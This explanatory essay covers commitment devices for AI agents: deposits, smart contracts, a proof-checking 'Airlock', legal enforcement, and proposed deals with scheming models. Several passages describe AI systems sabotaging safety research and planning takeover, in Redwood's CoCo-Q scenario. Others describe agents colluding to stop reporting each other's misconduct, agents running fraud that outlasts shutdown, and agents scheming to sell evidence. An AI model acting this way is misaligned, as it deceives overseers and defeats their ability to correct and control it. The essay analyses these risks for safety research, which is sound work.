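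The target may still be able to bargain after refusing. With a deposit of 2, the threatener loses 1 by punishing and 2 by backing down, so a payment of slightly more than 1 would persuade it to back down. The target would rather pay this than the original 4. The deposit must be at least 5 to ensure that the target can't settle for less than the original 4.

The target can use the same method to make its refusal believable, by depositing money that it will lose if it complies. The deposit would have to be more than 6, because being punished leaves the target 6 worse off than complying does. If both sides have already made their deposits, the target refuses and the threatener punishes, which is the worst outcome for the two of them together.

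Smart contracts also remove an obstacle that Schelling saw in the house buyer's bet. The seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet, but nobody can bribe a program. This matters most for threats, because once the target has refused, both sides would rather cancel the punishment. Letting the two parties cancel a contract by mutual consent would therefore weaken threats. It would weaken promises much less, because the party that is owed something can refuse to cancel. A blockchain that required this option in every contract could still support honest trade while making extortion harder.

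### What the contract can act on

A smart contract can act only on information that reaches the blockchain. Gans argues that code can express the fine print of an agreement but can't determine whether an event in the world has happened. Somebody has to report the event or a device has to record it.

Suppose the company buying chairs deposits $600, which the supplier will get if the second order doesn't arrive in March. If placing the order means making a payment on the same blockchain, the contract can check this directly. If the company orders by email, someone must report the order to the contract. The supplier would gain $600 by falsely denying that the order arrived, and the company would save $600 by falsely claiming to have sent it. A neutral reporter could settle the matter, but the company might offer that reporter a bribe of almost $600 to lie, so bribery is still possible even though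 the code seemed to rule it out.

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warned that research on cooperation between AIs often assumes an honest intermediary. They pointed to blockchains, where automated traders had spent years looking for ways around commitments, often with millions of dollars at stake. For example, the computers that add transactions to a blockchain also set the order of those transactions, so whoever runs one can see a pending trade, work out its effect and insert their own trade just before or after it.

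Commitment races make the order matter for threats as well. A public ledger may not settle who committed first, because an agent could pay to have its commitment recorded earlier or try to keep its rival's off the ledger. Sun and colleagues expected agents to compete to commit first, and mentioned network attacks that stop other agents' commitments from arriving.

Sun and colleagues also distinguished two ways to ensure that agents keep their commitments. Cryptography can prove that a particular program produced a particular result, but in 2023 this made even a small language model such as GPT-2 run 10 to 20 times more slowly. Most real systems instead monitor for violations and penalise them. This takes less computation, but it fails when cheating occasionally pays far more than usual. A deposit of 3 deters a trader who would gain 2 by cheating, but not one who could suddenly gain 200. They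 cite a case in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

### Keys, bugs and ways to undo a contract

Anyone with the private key to a blockchain address, a secret number that authorises payments, can spend the money held there, whoever owns it. If the company keeps a copy of its agent's key, it can empty the account before the agent makes a deposit. Once the money is in the contract, the key no longer gives access to it, but the company will control any refund. If a separate firm stores the account's keys, that firm can refuse to make the deposit.

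The code may contain mistakes. A contract might release a deposit too early or never release it. Nobody can normally change a contract once it is running, which makes its promise believable but also means that errors can't be fixed. Experts can misjudge even very short programs, as they did when they predicted that two copies of DUPOC would defect. Agents that write their own contracts will also face other agents looking for flaws to exploit.

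Smart contracts aren't always permanent, however. Marino and Juels (2026) acknowledge several exceptions in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. Some contracts include an "escape hatch" that lets someone change or stop them. The companies behind major stablecoins, which are digital currencies designed to keep a steady value, can freeze funds. Ethereum, a major blockchain, has at least once rolled back transactions that were supposed to be final. The supplier would need to check for these possibilities before relying on the deposit.

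### What an agent has to lose

A deposit deters an agent only if the agent, or somebody who controls it, minds losing the money. People usually do, because they could otherwise spend it. A language-model agent normally owns nothing, and when its session ends, it may never learn what happened to the deposit. Wyse and colleagues similarly argue that an agent may not have a lasting reputation to protect, since people can start and stop agents at will.

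In most cases, the principal is the one with a reason to keep the promise. If the chair-buying agent deposits $600 of the company's money, the company will lose the deposit unless the order is placed, so it will want whichever agent it uses in March to place the order. If a rival supplier offers to save the company $400, it will still order from the first supplier, because switching would lose it $600. The commitment is then the company's, and the agent only arranged it, which may be enough for the supplier.

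An agent can also respond to the deposit because of its instructions or training. Tewolde and colleagues prompted models to maximise their own points and explained how the contract would change their payoffs, and most models cooperated much more. But models don't respond to every penalty. In a game from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players decided how much of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. The option to punish others raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it lowered those of language-model agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

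The players in that game chose whether to punish each other, so the agents couldn't be sure what would happen if they contributed little. A smart contract states the penalty in advance and applies it automatically. This should be easier for an agent to take into account, if the scaffold puts the terms into its context when it has to decide. The deposit won't influence the agent that acts in March if that agent doesn't know about it.

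Deposits are least reliable when an agent's aims conflict with those of its principal. An agent colluding against the company that runs it may not care if the company loses $600. It could even use the company's money to strengthen the collusion. For example, two agents that are meant to report each other's misconduct could each make a deposit that they lose if they file a report. They wouldn't care about the loss itself, but they might care if it interfered with their plans or made their principals notice that something was wrong. The contract would also need a way to detect the report, and the agreement would be on a public ledger, where the company might discover it.

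### Harms from agents with money and contracts

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates dangers that ordinary bank accounts don't. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, and it has to know who its customers are. On a blockchain, there may be nobody who can do these things. An agent could set up a fraudulent scheme that keeps taking people's money after its operator has shut the agent down. It might do so on a criminal's instructions, by mistake, or because it found that fraud was an effective way to carry out a harmless-sounding instruction such as "increase our holdings".

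Blockchain accounts also don't normally carry their owners' names, so investigators may struggle to identify which agent is responsible, or whether an agent is involved. Of the concerns Marino and Juels raise, automatic payment is the most relevant to commitment. People who help with a crime usually have reason to doubt that they will be paid, and they can't sue if they aren't. A smart contract that pays automatically could remove that doubt and make it easier for an agent to recruit accomplices, some of whom might not know they were working for an AI.

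These dangers depend on what the agent can access. Marino and Juels note that authorities still have some control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, although determined users can often avoid these exchange points. They worry more about agents that run on decentralised networks instead of one company's servers, because it might be impossible to shut down either the agent or its contracts.

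They recommend testing agents before giving them access, limiting how much they can spend, requiring several key holders to approve a payment, and building kill switches into the contracts that agents create. A kill switch would make an agent's promises less reliable. If the company can use one to recover its $600, the supplier has little reason to trust the deposit. Spending limits and approval steps don't have this drawback, because they apply before the money goes into the contract and leave the deposit in place afterwards.

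## 2025 and 2026: escrow, checked actions and deals enforced by third parties

A deposit gives an agent's principal a reason to keep a promise, but the principal can still break the promise and lose the money. A third party could instead block any action by the agent that would break the agreement, before it takes effect. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a program that does this.

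### A program that checks every action

An agent's instructions are only text. The agent may misread them, a malicious email may talk it out of them, or its provider may have built it to favour the provider's own products. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore put the agent inside a program called the Airlock, which controls everything the agent can do:

1. The two sides sign a contract in a formal language. It sets out clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal, and what happens to the escrow.
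2. They choose a machine to run the Airlock and use remote attestation to check that it is running the published software.
3. The Airlock takes custody of whatever the contract covers, such as money or documents. The agent can affect the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract.
4. Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, it must supply a proof that the clauses will hold throughout the action. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.
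5. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock releases the escrow. If the deadline comes first, the Airlock refunds it.

Remote attestation lets people check what software a machine is running without visiting it. As the software loads, the processor computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one computed from the published software. They have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key, but they don't have to trust the machine's owner.

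Attestation would be less useful for checking the agent itself, because the chair supplier couldn't tell from the weights whether the agent would place the order in March. The Airlock is ordinary software that people can read, so once the parties know it is running, they can work out what it will do.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees, and may send the family's passport only to a designated consulate. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties agree in advance on the model and prompt that will rate hotels, and treat the resulting rating as the truth.

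The Airlock holds the passport and €300 in escrow, separate from the travel budget. The agency gets the €300 once its agent has booked all three nights and obtained the visa. The family gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass. The table shows what happens when the agent tries to cut corners.

| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Blocked, because the hotel has no rating |
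| Have the Belvedere rated | It gets a 5, too low to book |
| Ask for a better rating | The same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer |
| Have the Hotel Aurora rated and book a night for €900 | It gets an 8, and the booking goes through |
| Send the passport to an address given in a fraudulent email | Blocked, because the address isn't the consulate's |
| Collect the escrow while the visa is pending | Blocked, because the agent hasn't reached the goal |
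| Collect the escrow with the nights booked and the visa granted | The agency receives €300 |

The Airlock blocks these requests because the agent can't supply a valid proof for them. This means the Airlock doesn't need to detect the commission or the fraud.

### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. Let *C*(*s*) mean that the clauses hold in situation *s*, and let *D*(*s*, *s′*) mean that the action could lead from *s* to *s′* at some point while it runs. For every situation *s* that fits what the agent can see and satisfies *C*, the agent must prove that:

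- at least one *s′* satisfies *D*(*s*, *s′*)
- every *s′* that satisfies *D*(*s*, *s′*) also satisfies *C*

The second condition keeps the agent within its €2,000 budget. After spending €900, the agent can only make a booking whose highest possible cost is €1,100 or less. This rules out a booking that could cost €1,150, even if the hotel will probably charge less.

The first condition is needed because a statement about every outcome is automatically true if there are no outcomes. Without it, the agent could get approval for an action that the tool's description doesn't cover at all.

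Writing a proof takes time, and circumstances may change in the meantime. The Airlock keeps monitoring the contract with its own routine, which can close the contract if waiting longer might break a clause. The agent must prove that its action will still be safe after a stated number of steps of this routine. If more steps have passed, the Airlock won't carry out the action.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. The contract starts only in a situation that satisfies the clauses, and each later step comes with a proof that it preserves them. The theorem makes four assumptions:

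- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools might do.
- The Airlock's own routine starts the contract in compliance and keeps it there.
- The Airlock runs as designed.

None of these is about the agent, so the agency could replace its model without weakening the guarantee. The method also avoids the difficulty FairBot would have with a large neural network, because each proof is about a single action, not how the agent will behave.

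The assumption about tools may be the hardest to satisfy in practice. If a hotel can add a charge that the booking tool's description leaves out, the family may pay more than €2,000 even though every proof was valid. The clauses may also fail to capture what the family wanted, for example if a bad hotel gets an 8 because of flattering photos.

An agent that does nothing breaks no clause in the travel contract. The family would get its €300 back but no holiday. The parties could partly solve this through the procedure that closes the contract. If the chair buyer used an Airlock, the closing procedure might pay the supplier $600 at the end of March unless the agent had proved that it placed the second order. The procedure might even place the order itself, so the promise would no longer depend on what the agent or the company wanted in March.

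The current version covers one agent under one contract. A swap between two traders' agents, with both of them bound, would need an extension.

### Suing the principal

Companies usually rely on courts to enforce their agreements. Schelling counted the right to be sued as a privilege, and language-model agents don't have it. Ciliberto and colleagues, citing the United Nations' trade law commission, note that the law doesn't generally treat an AI agent as a person who can be liable for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may be.

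If the chair-buying agent agrees to a second order that never comes, the supplier would therefore have to sue the company. This has an advantage over trying to verify the agent, because the company can still owe the money after replacing or deleting the agent. But a lawsuit may cost more than the order is worth. The company may also argue that it never authorised the agent to promise a second order, or dispute what the agent agreed to.

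Some work on agent transactions is about making such disputes easier to settle. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* argues that developers have concentrated on letting agents move money and neglected the rest of a business relationship, including agreement, performance and dispute resolution. It presents a legal framework by Bridget McCormack, the association's chief executive, and David Fischer of the company Integra Ledger.

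The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard, records the terms an agent accepts before a purchase and halts higher-risk choices until a person approves them. *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The consumer has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it. A record like this would help the chair supplier prove what the agent had promised. The company would find it harder to disown the second order if a manager had approved it.

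A record of the terms doesn't show that anyone fulfilled them. Stone (2026) makes the same point about cryptographic proofs in *ADRP*, a draft protocol for disputes between agents. The chair supplier could have flawless proof of delivery and still have sent broken chairs, so somebody has to be able to hear a complaint after the software has reported success.

According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026), Delaware has proposed a new type of corporate entity for autonomous AI agents. Such an entity might give an agent assets of its own that a creditor could claim. But as Ciliberto and colleagues point out, a legal duty wouldn't by itself give an agent a reason to care about breaking it. If the new entity also shielded the company behind it from claims, the company could keep very little money in it, leaving the supplier worse off than if it had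 dealt with the company directly.

### Promises to a model that may be scheming

When a developer wants to make a deal with its own model, the usual problem is reversed, and the developer has to convince the model to trust it. This is hard because the developer controls the model's weights and context.

*Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why a developer might want such a deal. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing its own. In the paper's 2028 scenario, a model called CoCo-Q would like to seize power in March but knows it isn't capable enough, so it quietly sabotages safety research instead. The developer never finds out and in December deploys a more capable model, CoCo-R, which eventually takes over.

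Redwood proposes offering a model like CoCo-Q compensation for its help. The model might reveal that it is misaligned, stop its sabotage, report security flaws, or disclose the signals it uses to collude with other copies of itself. In return, the developer would donate money earmarked for the model's interests to a foundation. The foundation would let the model spend some of the money once people had confirmed part of its work. Most of the money would stay invested in escrow until people could judge the rest of the work.

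CoCo-Q might accept because its alternatives are poor. It has little chance of taking over by itself, and it can't be sure that a successor would share its goals or reward its help. It also can't negotiate with a successor that doesn't exist yet, but people can make it an offer now.

Suppose the model values a successful takeover at 100 and puts its chance of benefiting from one at 1%, so refusing the deal is worth 1 to it. If the deal is worth 5 and the model expects to receive the payment with probability *p*, it should accept when *p* is above 20%, because 5*p* is then greater than 1. Raising the offer to 20 would lower the threshold to 5%. The developer can make up for some distrust by offering more, but Redwood warns that implausibly large offers may be less credible. A company also can't honestly promise resources it will never control, such as a share of everything humanity owns in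 the future.

The model can't sue if the developer doesn't pay. Redwood's foundation would have trustees who represent the model's interests and can sign contracts on its behalf. The model would then mainly have to trust the foundation rather than the developer. Redwood expects that binding the trustees by law will be difficult, so it also recommends choosing trustees who care about the foundation's purpose.

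*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggested using ordinary contracts between people, an idea that came from a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The developer signs a contract with each of several people whom the model trusts. Each person publicly recommends that the model work for the developer, and the developer owes that person money if the model behaves as agreed and will use the money acceptably. Each person also promises the model to spend the money as it asks. A court could make the developer pay, but no court would enforce the promise to the model.

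Dividing the money among several people protects the model against a single betrayal. If the developer gives it all to one person who is 80% likely to keep the promise, the model has a 20% chance of getting nothing. With five such people deciding independently, that chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The average payment is still 80% of what the developer promised, so dividing the money helps most if the model cares more about getting something than about getting as much as possible. It doesn't help if the same event, such as the collapse of the courts, stops everyone from paying.

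One reader of the proposal suggested putting the money in escrow, so that the trusted people would only judge whether the model had met the conditions and wouldn't be tempted to keep the money. The developer would have to pay in advance, though the money could be held in an index fund until it was paid out. Another reader asked what would stop the developer from bankrupting the trusted people or quietly settling with them. Nardo later concluded that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, with less coming from legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

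Some supporters of these deals want to withhold large payments until people can detect and stop dangerous AIs, because a model might use the money to gain power. But the longer the model waits, the more chances people have to change their minds about paying. A small immediate payment requires less trust from both sides.

### Evidence that the developer controls

All these arrangements face the objection that the developer can fabricate whatever evidence the model sees. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have so much control over AIs that AIs are very vulnerable when they try to work out what is true. A developer could show a model a forged contract, a false news report about the foundation and a fake email from a trustee. It could also train the model on documents about events that never happened.

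The model has good reason to be suspicious, since researchers often test models by putting them in fictional situations without telling them. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood says developers have an especially strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing that they are misaligned. In the example above, the model needed to be more than 20% sure of being paid. If it can't tell genuine offers from tests, and fewer than one offer in five is genuine, it should refuse all of them.

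In reply to this objection, Nardo distinguished between tight and loose deployment. In a tight deployment, the developer filters and edits everything the model reads, so credible promises may be impossible. In a loose deployment, the model browses the internet and deals with many people, so it would be much harder for the developer to simulate a consistent world in which a deal existed. Nardo's example was a promise from Wei Dai, the engineer who proposed that AIs could merge. A developer could forge an email from Dai more easily than a video call. But a model in a loose deployment is also harder to monitor, so the developer may have to accept more danger to be believed.

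Another reply is for the developer to adopt rules about when it may lie. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is meant to let models trust a company when it makes an honest offer. As Transformer describes it, the company would mark real situations and genuine offers with an "honest" tag and compensate models that it deceives in safety tests. Redwood similarly suggests a marker that only the developer can produce and a norm against lying when it is present. The company could still attach the marker to a lie, but if later models learned of it, the marker would no longer be credible. A company that expects to need many deals therefore has a reason to use it honestly.

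A third argument is that the model may do best to plan for the case in which the world is roughly as it appears, because if the developer can fake everything, none of the model's choices can improve its situation. This only justifies setting aside total deception. A particular offer could still be false, though it is easier to believe if faking the evidence would cost the developer more than paying what it offered.

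Developers can also build a record of keeping their word. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do instead of deceiving them. In one version, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to bring its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model will object honestly when given a way to do so than that payment can buy its cooperation.

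### The model's side of the deal

The developer also needs a reason to believe the model. This is easiest when the developer can check what it is buying. If the model points out a flaw in the developer's security, engineers can confirm the flaw before the developer pays. A confession is less useful because sceptics may not believe it. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggested paying something for an admission of misalignment and more for compelling evidence.

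A promise to stop sabotaging research or never to attempt a takeover is much harder to check. Redwood proposes keeping records of what the model did so that people can judge them later, when they may have much better tools for reading its motives. The model would get most of its payment from escrow only if it passed this review, which would give it a reason not to cheat. The payment would also give it a stake in a future that people control. Neither incentive would deter a model that came to expect a successful takeover, and Nardo limits the proposal to models that can't expect one.

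It is unclear whom the deal would bind. A developer may negotiate with a model in one session while thousands of other copies work elsewhere, unaware of the agreement. Redwood suggests adding a summary of the deal to the start of later sessions or training the model on documents about it, and thinks training is probably the best option. Training would change the model's weights, with the model's agreement, so that it would remember its promise.

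This is the closest these proposals come to the early idea of self-modification, but the developer makes the change. The training is meant to teach the model about the promise, rather than to make the model value keeping it. A developer that could reliably train a scheming model to keep its word could probably also train it to stop scheming, and would then have less need for a deal.

A model may also accept a deal that it can't fulfil. Redwood notes that a model with nothing to confess might agree for no particular reason, or that only one of the characters a model can adopt might be scheming. Paying only models that are scheming would solve this but could encourage scheming. Transformer points out that a model that learns of a $5,000 reward for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme to produce evidence it can sell.

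The legal scholar Peter Salib told Transformer that even a deal that goes roughly to plan might be a poor bargain for the model. Once the model reveals that it is misaligned, its developer may retrain it or refuse to deploy it. The offer has to compensate for this loss as well as the risk of not being paid.

Some critics don't want people to make such promises at all. Stephen Fowler, replying to Nardo, argued that the research would make credible blackmail threats more likely and give an AI more ways to manipulate society. Fowler also worried that individual researchers might start negotiating with dangerous models without approval. A foundation known to pay AIs for good behaviour could attract demands from AIs that threaten bad behaviour. It would need to refuse extortion as reliably as it paid what it owed, and the trustees might find refusing difficult when the threat was serious.

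### Whether enforcers could help agents collude

An enforcer that makes honest agreements reliable might also make collusion reliable. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that is told to find the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. If two companies' agents agreed never to pay more than $120 for a chair, each company would gain by secretly offering $125 when chairs are scarce, so the agreement would need enforcement.

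Courts won't enforce an illegal price-fixing agreement, and suing over one would reveal it. An arbitrator, an escrow agent or a foundation's trustees can also read the terms and refuse to take part. In this respect, human enforcers are safer than a smart contract that runs whatever code it receives.

The Airlock is closer to a smart contract. Anyone may host one, and it checks proofs without judging a contract's purpose. Even a host that read every contract might miss this agreement, because "pay no more than $120 per chair" looks like an ordinary budget limit. The host would have to notice that competing buyers had signed matching limits and shown them to each other. However, the Airlock keeps a log of every accepted request, which investigators could use if they obtained it.

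Agents would find it harder to use an Airlock against the company that runs them. The two agents that are supposed to report each other's misconduct could in theory enter an Airlock whose contract included no tool for filing reports. But they can't enter one unless the company has given them the necessary access, and the company would probably notice when their reports stopped.

The company could also compete with the agents' pact. Redwood's proposed deal pays a model for disclosing the signals it uses to collude, so either agent could accept the deal and reveal them. If both agents believed the company would pay, their pact would last only as long as each valued staying silent more than the payment.
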